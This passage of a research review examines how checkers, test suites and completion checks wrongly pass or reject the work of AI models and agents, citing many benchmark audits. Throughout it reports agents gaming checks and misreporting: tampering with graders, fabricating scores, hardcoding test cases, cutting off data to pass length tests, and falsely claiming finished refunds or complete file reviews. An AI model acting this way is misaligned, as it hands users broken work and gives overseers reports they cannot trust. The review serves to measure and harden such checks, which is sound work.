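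The cascade's verdicts change when the reference is 10,000 because the permitted error reaches 1 there. Its overall false positive rate on off-by-one answers was 16.0%, but that rate depends mostly on the test set, in which 206 of the 1,287 references were 10,000 or more. It would be zero if every reference were below 10,000 and 100% if every reference were 10,000 or more.

The fault also occurs outside the audit, since ModelScope's checker uses the same tolerance. NVIDIA recommends setting the tolerance according to the units and precision of each task. Its example allows an error of one part in a million, which by the same arithmetic would only move the threshold to 1,000,000. For questions that ask for a count, a checker could avoid the problem by requiring whole numbers to match exactly.

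### How many rejected answers were correct

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined only answers that a checker had rejected. They had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer more than 250,000 maths problems four times each, and graded the answers with Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker that recognises some equivalent LaTeX expressions. It rejected about 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. Two language models then re-examined these responses, and the researchers counted a response as correct only if both approved it.

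By this count, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers read a random sample of 200 of the 87,000 and disagreed with the models on one. Because both models had to agree, the count may have missed some false rejections. In one of the dataset's sources, a collection of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejections were wrong.

The 38% in *TinyV* is a share of the rejected responses, although the abstract presents it as a share of all the model's responses. It measures how often a rejection is wrong, whereas the false negative rate is the share of correct answers that a checker rejects. That rate can be roughly estimated. Four answers to each of 250,000 problems make a million responses, of which about 774,000 are outside the rejected group. If Prime Verifier correctly approved all 774,000, it rejected about one in ten correct answers. The true share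 would be higher if many of the 774,000 were wrong or had no boxed answer. The estimate is within the range of 7% to 14% that Huang and colleagues found on average in maths.

The most common cause of these errors was ordinary language in the answer or the reference. Next came differences in formatting, then in notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other. Xu and colleagues sorted the errors into 31 subcategories, which suggests that a programmer adding rules one at a time would need a long time to cover them. Like Huang and colleagues, they improved training by having a language model reconsider the rejected answers.

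On short mathematical answers, a rule-based checker's approvals are usually right, and its main error is rejecting correct answers. The approvals are this reliable partly because the models in these tests solved many of the problems. On Skywork-OR1, Math-Verify had a precision of 98.8% and a recall of 87.7%. If half of the responses were correct, it approved about 1.1% of the wrong ones. With the same error rates and a model that solved only 5% of its problems, about 19% of the approvals would be wrong.

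## Tests and state checks that pass wrong work by coding and tool-using agents

In a talk reported by Lorica (2026) in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described a coding agent that made a key-value store, a simple database that saves values under names, about six times faster. The new version passed its tests, but it had stopped storing data. According to *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper Stoica co-wrote, the benchmark used predictable test values, which let the agent's program keep only a seed, a number from which it could recalculate each value on request. The program returned every test value correctly but would have lost a real user's data.

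Krentsel and colleagues trace the failure to written requirements that did not require the store to keep whatever a client supplies, and to predictable test values that did not resemble real data. Unpredictable values would have exposed this shortcut, but the requirement would still have been missing. Tests can also miss violations of written requirements. A formal proof can in principle rule out such violations, but it can't show that the requirements or the assumed conditions are complete.

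### What a wrong solution has to satisfy

Scripts that grade agents commonly run tests, compare a database with an expected end state, or search the output for a string. According to *UTBoost* (2025), SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues, runs two sets of tests on an agent's patch. One set must go from failing to passing, and the other must keep passing. A wrong patch passes if it behaves correctly on the inputs in those tests.

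*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from another coding benchmark, where the tests compared the lengths of two pieces of compressed data. One agent's patch cut the end off the compressed data whenever it was too long. The length was then acceptable, but the data no longer formed a valid compressed file, and no test tried to decompress it.

A comparison of end states cannot detect anything that leaves no trace in the database. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on simulated customer service and compares the database after each conversation with the correct final state. If a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should look up the booking and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports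 that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks.

Some τ-bench tasks also require a particular string in the agent's replies. When that string is as short as "4", an agent can pass by returning all the data it has, because the check does not test whether the "4" answers the customer's question.

### Searching for wrong patches that pass

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how many coding tasks have tests that pass a patch even though it behaves differently from the reference fix, known as the gold patch. The audit covers R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that professional developers had screened for fair tests and clear descriptions.

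Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 a set of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, the model saw the issue, the tests the fix had to pass and the first 30 lines of the gold patch. It then wrote as many as three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Of the 127 patches Rajan ran, 25 passed, across 14 tasks.

A patch that passes may still be a correct fix, whatever the model intended. Rajan therefore compared each passing patch with the gold patch, first as text and then by running both. Another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran the script on both versions. A task counted as "hackable" if any result differed.

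| Model that wrote the patches | Tasks that accept a patch with different behaviour | Tasks where the difference affects an input in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the gold excerpt, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The rates depend on the attacking model as much as on the tests, since the same 49 test suites accepted far more wrong patches from the stronger model. The last row is closest to training, where the model does not normally see the reference fix. The right-hand column is the safer measure of wrong patches, because two valid fixes can behave differently on inputs the issue doesn't cover.

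The first version of the audit reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4, and Gupta and Joshi quote almost the same figure in their survey. Execution and text comparison later showed that three of the 14 tasks had accepted only the gold patch. This mistake is easy to make. When Rajan hid the gold excerpt from Sonnet 5.5, 28 of its 91 passing patches matched the gold patch, either because the model remembered the fix or because solving the problem was the shortest way to pass the tests.

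The evidence from R2E-Gym is weaker. Four of 16 usable tasks accepted an attacking patch, but on two of them every passing patch had the same declared strategy as the real fix, and Rajan had not kept the complete files needed to check. The count is therefore 2 to 4 tasks, or 12.5% to 25%, which makes the survey's "at least 25.0%" the top of the range.

### Wrong passes from agents that were trying to solve the task

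An attack can expose a gap in a test suite that an agent in normal use may never find. Rajan also examined runs from SWE-smith, a public dataset whose creators had kept each run for training because its patch passed the tests. Of 873 patches whose text differed from the reference fix, 169 (19.4%) gave a different result from that fix on a case that the issue describes. A model reviewer judged 60 of them wrong (6.9% of the 873) and called most of the others harmless differences, such as in ordering or formatting. A second model, which did not see the first one's verdicts, agreed on 56 and marked 32 more as wrong. No person labelled these cases.

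TestJack, an automated auditor that examines runs that have already passed a benchmark, produces a much higher estimate. One agent breaks the task description into requirements, looks for those that the patch may violate and writes tests for them. Each test must fail on the patch and pass on the reference solution, because a test written only from the description may expect the wrong result. A second agent then checks the test against the description alone and rejects it if it requires something the description does not request, since a test written only from the reference may fail a valid alternative.

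Across five benchmarks, TestJack rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing runs, or 34.4%. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark whose creators had tried to avoid weak tests, it rejected 43.5% of passing runs. But Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong fixes among 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches from a public leaderboard, or 0.9%.

The models and runs differ, but much of the gap between Rajan's and TestJack's rates probably comes from how each decides which differences matter. In Rajan's sample, 542 patches (40%) gave a different result from the reference on a stated requirement, which is close to TestJack's rejection rate. Two model reviewers agreed that 47 of these were wrong. A stricter review then confirmed 12 (0.9% of the sample), judged 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. Rajan's 0.9% is a deliberate lower bound, whereas TestJack rejects a patch after a single failed test that its reviewer considers valid. Human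 labels on a shared sample would help show which rate is closer to the truth.

### Tests written by language models

The obvious repair is to add tests that the wrong patches fail, which a language model can write cheaply. Rajan tried this on 11 tasks, eight of which accepted a confirmed wrong patch. Sonnet 4 wrote the tests, and a gate discarded any test that the gold patch failed, because it would reject correct work.

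Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result at the gate, 65 (61.9%) failed on the gold patch. Rajan examined six faulty tests closely and found ordinary bugs, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation. Without the gate, these tests would have rejected correct patches instead of passing wrong ones.

A repair needs a test that passes on the gold patch and fails on the wrong patch. The loop relied on a language model to judge whether the test failed on the wrong patch. Rajan later ran the tests and could settle 61 of the model's claims that a test blocked a wrong patch, of which only 31 were right. In the loop without a gate, the model reported seven of the eight tasks repaired, and execution confirmed one.

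In the loop with the gate, the model reported five repairs and execution confirmed two, but a bug makes this comparison unreliable. The program took its patches from a results file that a later run had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 differed from the ones Rajan had verified. A separate script applied whichever parts of a patch fitted, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. Neither fault raised an error, so the audit's own rule layer could return a verdict on a patch it had only partly applied.

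Later results are much better. Rajan now counts a repair only if the test passes on the reference and fails on the wrong patch when run on both. By that standard, the process produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data. For the other 34, none of the model's tests met both conditions.

### Tests that reject correct work

Test suites also reject correct work. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It withdrew the recommendation in July, after the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* led it to estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

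An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks from their instructions, tests and past attempts by models. Investigating agents then examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

Only part of that total concerns false success signals. OpenAI uses the label "low-coverage tests" for tests that check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The agents and researcher gave this label to 4.1% of the benchmark, roughly 15% of the tasks they called broken. The engineers chose it as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, roughly 28% of the tasks they called broken. The other categories, which mostly make correct work fail, were tests that demand unstated implementation details, descriptions that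 omit requirements the tests enforce, and misleading descriptions.

The audit may have missed many tasks that accept wrong work, because its filter looked partly at past failures, and a wrong patch that passes leaves none. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a repaired benchmark of 642 tasks. 23 engineers spent 404 hours on it, partly to harden the tests. Rajan then used Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 of the repaired tasks and found that 23 still accepted a wrong patch. One of these patches replaced a general query rewriter with a table of the queries in the tests.

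Both kinds of error arise because, as OpenAI points out, developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one particular change, not to define what any acceptable solution must do. Such tests can require a function name that isn't in the issue and still leave most of the feature untested.

### Security patches that stop a crash

Benchmarks of security repairs often test a patch by running a proof of concept, an input known to trigger the flaw, and checking whether the program still crashes. A patch can pass by blocking that crash without correcting the fault behind it.

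In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) collected 112 real bugs from 84 open-source projects. For each bug, they also extracted the tests that the project's maintainers had added with their own fix. The agents did not see these tests.

| Model | Patch stops the crash | Patch passes the project's older tests | Patch passes the maintainers' new tests |
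|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed the maintainers' tests. Nearly every patch passed the older tests, so those tests did little to identify the bad ones.

A bug in PHP's `range()` function, which builds a list of values between two endpoints, shows how a faulty patch can pass existing tests. Some mixtures of argument types made the function treat a non-text value as text and crash the program. The maintainers corrected the rule that classifies the arguments. A more defensive patch raises an error just before the crash would occur. Both patches stop the crash and pass the older tests, but the defensive one also rejects a legitimate call that mixes a number with a number written as text. It fails only the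 new test that the maintainers added.

A patch can fail the maintainers' tests even if it removes the flaw. In the PHP case, the defensive patch prevents the crash but breaks a feature. Other patches may differ from the maintainers' design in a detail that the bug report didn't specify, a problem OpenAI also found in SWE-Bench Pro. One-third is therefore a fair estimate of how often the crash check and the maintainers' tests disagree, but it probably overstates how often the vulnerability survives.

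The maintainers' tests can also fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. In one run, an agent fixed a bug correctly and updated the project's test file. The grading script then tried to insert the maintainers' tests into the same file, hit a conflict and recorded a failure. Le and colleagues report that such conflicts could affect up to 32% of cases in a full run. Their script now restores the original test files before it adds the new ones.

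Other work supports the general finding. *SoK* (2026), a review of the AI Cyber Challenge run by the US defence research agency DARPA, puts the share of semantically incorrect patches at 38–46% for two general-purpose agents and 16–21% for the more accurate competition systems. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the tasks in SEC-bench, an earlier benchmark that checks a single crashing input. It warns that this score could include patches that only suppress the crash and patches the model remembered from public code.

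### Listing cases instead of finding the rule

A checker can test every example in a task and still approve an answer that doesn't do what the task asks. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies puzzles in which a model reads descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and has to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car".

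The usual checker applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and compares the predicted labels with the correct ones. This avoids the false rejections of a string comparison, but a model can also pass by listing the correct label for each train (train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound, and so on). Such a list can't be used to classify a new train.

Helff and colleagues detect such lists by also checking each answer on a renamed copy of the puzzle. Train 0 might become train 7, while the colours, other properties and relations between trains and cars stay the same. A rule about red cars still gives the right labels after the renaming, but a list of names does not, even when the model has phrased it as a rule about particular named cars. An answer that passes the original check but fails the renamed one counts as a shortcut.

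| Model | Shortcuts on 250 medium puzzles | Shortcuts on 250 hard puzzles | Hard puzzles solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low reasoning effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 1% |

GPT-5 Nano took the shortcut on 74% of the hard puzzles and found a real rule on about 3%. By these figures, roughly 96% of the ordinary checker's approvals for that model were wrong. On the 250 easiest puzzles, it took no shortcuts and solved 99%, so a developer who tested the checker only on easy puzzles would have seen no problem.

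All the models that took shortcuts were trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, although this is only probable for OpenAI's models because OpenAI does not publish its methods. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 also had this training but took no shortcuts. In a controlled experiment, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in the checker that supplied the reward. With the ordinary checker, shortcuts appeared about halfway through 500 training steps and kept increasing. With the renamed check, the gap between the two scores stayed near zero.

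The renamed check could also pass a model that describes each eastbound train by its particular combination of colours and cars, because that description doesn't depend on the names. Detecting this would require new trains that follow the same rule.

### A correct end state reached by breaking the rules

Deployers who care how an agent works need to check more than the final database. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined successful τ-bench runs by three models. A GPT-5 judge read the company policy, the expected solution and the full record of each run. A run still counted as a success only if the agent had followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, done what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

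| Model | Retail success, τ-bench | Retail success, stricter standard | Airline success, τ-bench | Airline success, stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the original successes failed the stricter standard, depending on the model and domain. The models' ranking also changed. Mistral had beaten Kimi in retail, but it often invented prices or flight details and misread what customers wanted, errors that can leave the final database unchanged.

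The researchers read all 131 airline successes that the judge had rejected and agreed with it on about 94–95% of them. They did not check the accepted runs as thoroughly, so the number of missed violations is less certain. The standard also gives every fault equal weight, so a run fails whether the agent makes a forbidden change to a booking or leaves one question unanswered. The 78% therefore measures how often something went wrong, but not how much harm it would have caused.

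*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found a procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs that had received a perfect score on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Some of these violations were minor, such as adding two prices without the required calculator tool, so whether all 48 runs count as failures depends on how failure is defined.

*BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, reports more serious violations. Agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921. In 164 runs the agent lacked a necessary permission, usually the patient's consent. Claude Opus 5 would rank first on outcomes alone, since it reached the required ones in 81.6% of its runs, but it broke a rule in 36% of those successes.

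### Agents that exploit the grader, and what hardening achieves

Some agents interfere with the check or find the answers stored beside it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026, at the machine-learning conference ICML) measures how often agents do this when an honest solution is available. The benchmark gives agents multi-step tasks in data processing, log analysis, file reconstruction and performance work. A separate grader that the agent cannot reach recalculates the correct result, and a set of rules searches each run's log for exploits.

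Thaman sorts the exploits into six kinds:

- using answers or metadata that the task setup left within reach;
- altering the code or settings that measure the result;
- skipping required steps and fabricating their output;
- satisfying a shallow format check without doing the work;
- tailoring a solution to the visible tests;
- disrupting the evaluation to avoid a bad score.

In one run, a visible checker confirmed only that a report contained three scores in the right format and that a model file existed. The agent invented plausible scores and submitted an empty model file. A hidden recalculation of the scores exposed this, but a deployer with only the visible checker would have recorded a success.

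Across 13 models, the share of runs that contained an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Some runs with exploits still produced a correct result, so these figures are not false positive rates. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training, had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning raised the rate but doesn't prove it, because the two models differ in all of their later training.

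Thaman then hardened the environment by varying intermediate outputs, verifying each step, protecting the grading files, rejecting output the parser could not read and restricting which files the agent could open. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. (The simple average of the 13 published rates is 4.6%, so the 6.5% probably includes other runs, such as longer chains of tasks.) The largest single reduction, 41.5%, came from protecting the grader and tightening its parsing, followed by 36.9% from restricting file access.

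Such measures would not have stopped the key-value store or the lists of trains, because those programs did not tamper with the grader. They gave correct answers on every test the checker ran, and only a better test would have exposed them.

A low exploit rate on easy tasks may not hold on harder ones. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and more steps, but left the opportunities for cheating unchanged. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including from 0% to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. The increase for Sonnet 4.5 is too small to be significant by itself.

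## Completion checks and what the agent then tells the user

Suppose a customer-service agent writes "your refund of $245 has been processed" when no refund exists. The error can enter by three routes:

- **Repeated status:** the refund tool returns "success" without making the refund, and the model passes this on.
- **Unprompted claim:** nothing reports success, perhaps because the model never called the tool, but the model claims it anyway.
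- **Claim taken as proof:** a rule finds a completion phrase in the model's message and marks the run as successful.

Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* applies two regexes, only to failed runs. One lists completion phrases and the other lists admissions of failure. The refund message matches the completion regex on both "has been" and "refund of $", and it contains none of the listed admissions, such as "I cannot" or "unable to process". If a deployer used these regexes to close support tickets, the agent's claim would be treated as proof, and this ticket would close as resolved without a check of the payment records. "Your refund request has been declined" would also close as a success, because "has been" is enough for a match.

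### What completion checks test

A completion check determines whether an agent has finished and whether the run counts as a success. Some checks look for a stop phrase such as "[DONE]", which shows only that the model wrote it. Others accept an exit code of 0. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) describes a run in which the agent left no Python file, but the benchmark's script recorded the task as done because the program had exited with code 0.

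Other checks require certain files to exist or to have changed. In *I shipped a regex to catch AI agents*, Takayuki Kawazoe recounts six months with such a check. Kawazoe's software gives tickets to a coding agent, which writes and commits the code. One agent committed a test file without the code it was meant to test, and the run still exited with 0. Kawazoe then wrote a regex to collect file names from each ticket, and the check failed any run that had not changed all of those files.

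The guard caught a real omission early on, but about half of the tickets named no file, and it let those runs through unchecked. It also rejected correct work when a ticket mentioned a file only as background. Kawazoe made it skip sections with headings such as "References", in English and Japanese, but engineers kept using new headings. Finally, an agent correctly found that a task needed no work, but installing packages had changed an unrelated file. That change triggered the guard's check, which failed the run because the file named in the ticket was unchanged. The fix was to trust the agent's statement that there was nothing to do, although Kawazoe had built the guard to avoid trusting such statements.

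Kawazoe deleted the guard and about 280 unit tests, and kept the test commands that each ticket could already specify. Kawazoe argues that these commands catch everything the guard caught. Whether they do depends on how good the commands are, since automated tests had also passed on the run that prompted the guard. The account gives no error rates for either check.

### Gates that must pass before "done"

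Deng built a system called Autopilot around gates, which are commands that have to run and pass before an agent can move to the next step. A model turns the user's goal into a series of steps, each with its own gate. The surrounding software can report "done" only after the gates have passed, and otherwise the run stalls.

Deng proves that Autopilot cannot falsely report success if three things hold: a gate passes only when its condition is true, only passing gates lead to "done", and the gates' conditions together amount to the goal. The third is the hardest to guarantee because a model writes the gates. In an early trial, the request was for `hello.py` and a test, but a weak model wrote gates for `hellopy.py` and none for the test. The agent passed every gate, so Autopilot reported success.

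Deng therefore added an audit of the plan before any work starts. A script checks that the plan mentions the file names in the goal, along with tests and rejected inputs if the goal calls for them. A language model then compares the plan with the goal. If either check finds a gap, the run stalls.

The main experiment compares Autopilot with two other systems. StateFlow also divides work into steps but does not require a gate to pass before it reports "done", and Reflexion has the agent review its own attempts. Each system made 1,050 runs of up to ten minutes, covering 20 small programming tasks and 50 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. Deng counts a fabrication when a system reports "done" but a hidden check rejects the work.

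| | Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrications, small frontier model | 2.9% | 22.3% | 64.6% |
| Fabrications, mid-tier coding model | 0% | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Fabrications, mid-tier reasoning model | 0% | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Fabrications, all runs | 0.95% | 8.1% | 25.05% |
| Correct work reported as done, all runs | about 8% | 9% | 28% |
| Share of "done" reports that were wrong | about 11% | 48% | 47% |

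Autopilot's 0.95% is a share of all runs, and in most of those it never reported success. When it did, it was wrong about one time in nine, compared with about half the time for the other two systems.

On the harder tasks, from SWE-bench Lite, Autopilot solved none in 750 runs. It stalled in 745 and falsely reported success in five, compared with 253 false reports from StateFlow. Across both sets of tasks, 93.3% of Autopilot's stalls came from the audit, before the agent had done anything. Autopilot therefore made fewer false reports on SWE-bench Lite mostly because it refused to start, so the result is little evidence of how well the gates work. On the small tasks, the fabrication rates were 1.7% for Autopilot and 3.3% for StateFlow, a difference that could be due to chance.

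In a pilot with 35 runs, the audit also blocked seven that Deng believes would have produced correct programs.

Deng's own scoring script also failed at first. An invalid setting prevented Reflexion and StateFlow from producing any model output, and the script scored all their runs as fabrications. Deng fixed the setting and repeated all 2,100 runs.

### How often failed runs end in a false claim

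To study unprompted claims, Advani collected 9,876 public runs by eight models or model families on τ²-bench. The agents failed 1,730 of them. The regexes classed 616 of the failures (35.6%) as false completion claims and 753 as honest failures. The other 361 were ambiguous because their closing messages matched both regexes or neither.

| Domain | Failed runs | False completion claims | Honest failures | Ambiguous |
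|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In telecom, the simulated user can check whether the agent's actions worked, which may discourage or expose false claims. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because telecom is only one domain, with 15 false claims, and its tasks differ from the others in many ways. The rate of false claims also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action must have worked instead of checking.

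Human labels agreed with the regexes on 91.5% of 200 sampled failures and with GPT-5 on 83.5%. The sample excluded the ambiguous runs, so it does not show how many false claims the regexes missed.

If these regexes were used as a completion check, they would pass the same 616 failed runs, a false positive rate of 35.6%. Even if they also passed all 8,146 successful runs, 7% of the passed runs would be failures overall, and 11% to 12% in airline and retail. These shares are this low only because the agents completed 82% of the tasks.

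Advani also studied 8,190 runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping. When an agent finishes, it writes a status of "success" or "fail" to a database. Two of the four agent designs, called react and plan_exec, wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail". A completion check based on this field would show only that the agent had stopped.

The other two designs sometimes wrote "fail", but 1,425 of their 2,014 "success" statuses (71%) were wrong. Advani's headline figure of 75.8% has a different denominator. It is the share of "success" statuses among failed runs that had a status. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, date from 2023 and 2024, so neither rate is a good estimate for current agents, though a status field whose only possible value is "success" would be just as uninformative with a newer model.

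### Detecting false claims from the text

Advani then tested whether software can tell false completion claims from genuine successes without access to the database. The test used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false claim receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Five language models judged whether an agent's runs were complete, each under several prompts. The highest score was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it did not see the agent's closing message. It scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions. Three of the judges were much more likely to rate a run as complete if the closing message sounded confident, whether or not the agent had succeeded.

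Simple classifiers trained on words and word pairs scored 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks not in their training data. When trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, they scored 0.67 to 0.70, only slightly better than the best judge. Adding 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain brought one of them back to 0.83.

These results may be circular, because the regexes select false claims by their closing words and the classifiers learn from the same words. Hiding the 30 most informative words and phrases reduced the AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939, and a classifier given no closing message still scored 0.924. But in at least the first of these tests, the same tasks could appear in both training and testing, so the classifier may have partly learned which tasks agents tend to fail.

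As a further control, Advani trained a classifier on AppWorld, with only the sequence of app calls as input and labels taken from the status field. It scored 0.95, but every run in the test had failed, so the classifier was predicting whether the agent had written "success" or "fail", which a deployer could look up. The judges' best AppWorld score of 0.54 is equally hard to interpret, since a perfect judge would mark every run as failed and score 0.5.

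Advani also reports that flagging the most suspicious 10% of runs catches 72% of false claims with a classifier and 13% with the best judge. The published precision figures imply that false claims made up about 7% of the classifier's sample but about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge could catch only about 22% of false claims by flagging a tenth of the runs. AUROC does not depend on how common false claims are, and the classifiers still score higher on it within a familiar domain, at least against these judges.

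### Claims of a complete review

Agents also make false claims when the task is feasible and nothing is broken. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* with a test suite, OverclaimBench. In it, agents review sets of files, such as a software team's backlog, a collection of mathematical proofs or the code of a billing service. All the files fit in each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

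A script goes through the record of tool calls and counts a file as opened if the agent saw at least one line unique to it. Claude Opus 4.8 then compares the agent's report with the list of opened files. The researchers tested 12 models in 1,140 runs.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opened every file | 366 | – |
| Incomplete, and the agent claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
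| Incomplete, and the agent did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Incomplete, and the agent admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports from those runs were misleading. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Some models mostly made false claims of full coverage, while others mostly failed to mention the unopened files. Claude Fable 5 claimed full coverage in 74% of its incomplete reviews. Grok 4.6 did so in only 10%, but it didn't mention the gap in another 66%.

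If a completion check accepted the statement "I reviewed every file", 409 of its 775 approvals (53%) on these runs would be wrong, even if all 366 complete reviews included the statement. Counting the opened files in the tool record would avoid this error without a language model.

In a separate experiment with six of the models, agents opened more files when they were required to delegate work to subagents. Of the reviews that were still incomplete, 83% to 100% were misleading, depending on the model.

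Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, so a false claim is not a sign of especially poor work, but it gives the user no reason to check for missed defects.

These rates come from five demanding scenarios, which the researchers designed mainly by testing Claude Opus. They made the file sets large and complex partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 coding sessions from ordinary use. In one session, an agent said it had converted a project's integration tests after deleting one it could not convert. The 2% is a share of all sessions and covers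 only severe cases, so it does not contradict the 80%.

False reports also take up users' time. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Dongmei Zhang (2026) examined cases in which the agent later admitted to a false report. Users needed an average of 4.3 more turns to deal with the problem, and the recorded response and execution time was about 13 minutes. The sample does not include false reports that nobody noticed.

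### When a tool returns the wrong status

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tests what a model reports when a tool returns nothing usable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had to look up a value, such as an account balance, with a tool that always failed. In some cases the tool returned "status: error". In others it returned "status: ok" with data that was redacted, corrupted, outdated, empty, cut off or missing the necessary field.

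With an ordinary deployment prompt, the model never gave a dishonest answer after "status: error". After "status: ok", in about 19% of cases it invented a value, passed on the unusable value from the tool, or gave a false reason for not answering. The rate was highest, at 45.3%, when the tool had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]". The researchers report the same failure in three other models.

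Instructing the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer reduced the overall rate of dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%. A regex can read this line, which was accurate at least 99.7% of the time. A rule that relies on a model's own statement can therefore work well when the statement is about data the model has just seen.

Other experiments confirm that agents handle reported errors better than silent ones. In the 1,920 trials of *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated a fault as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool reported an error and 58.8% of the time when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without a fault, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) finds that 6% to 26% of runs with an injected fault end in a confident fabrication,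 usually because the agent accepted bad data the first time it appeared.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that agents still gave a wrong answer in 70.1% of cases after being warned that a result was suspect. Telling them they could answer "cannot be determined" reduced the rate to 18.2%, but only enforcement by the surrounding software worked reliably across models.

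Most of this evidence concerns bad data, but in the refund example a tool confirms an action that never happened. There is little evidence on that kind of failure. The closest experiment is in *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026). Agents had to create an issue and a report on a private copy of GitLab, a code-hosting service, and then verify them. In one condition, the agent received a forged verification result although no check had run.

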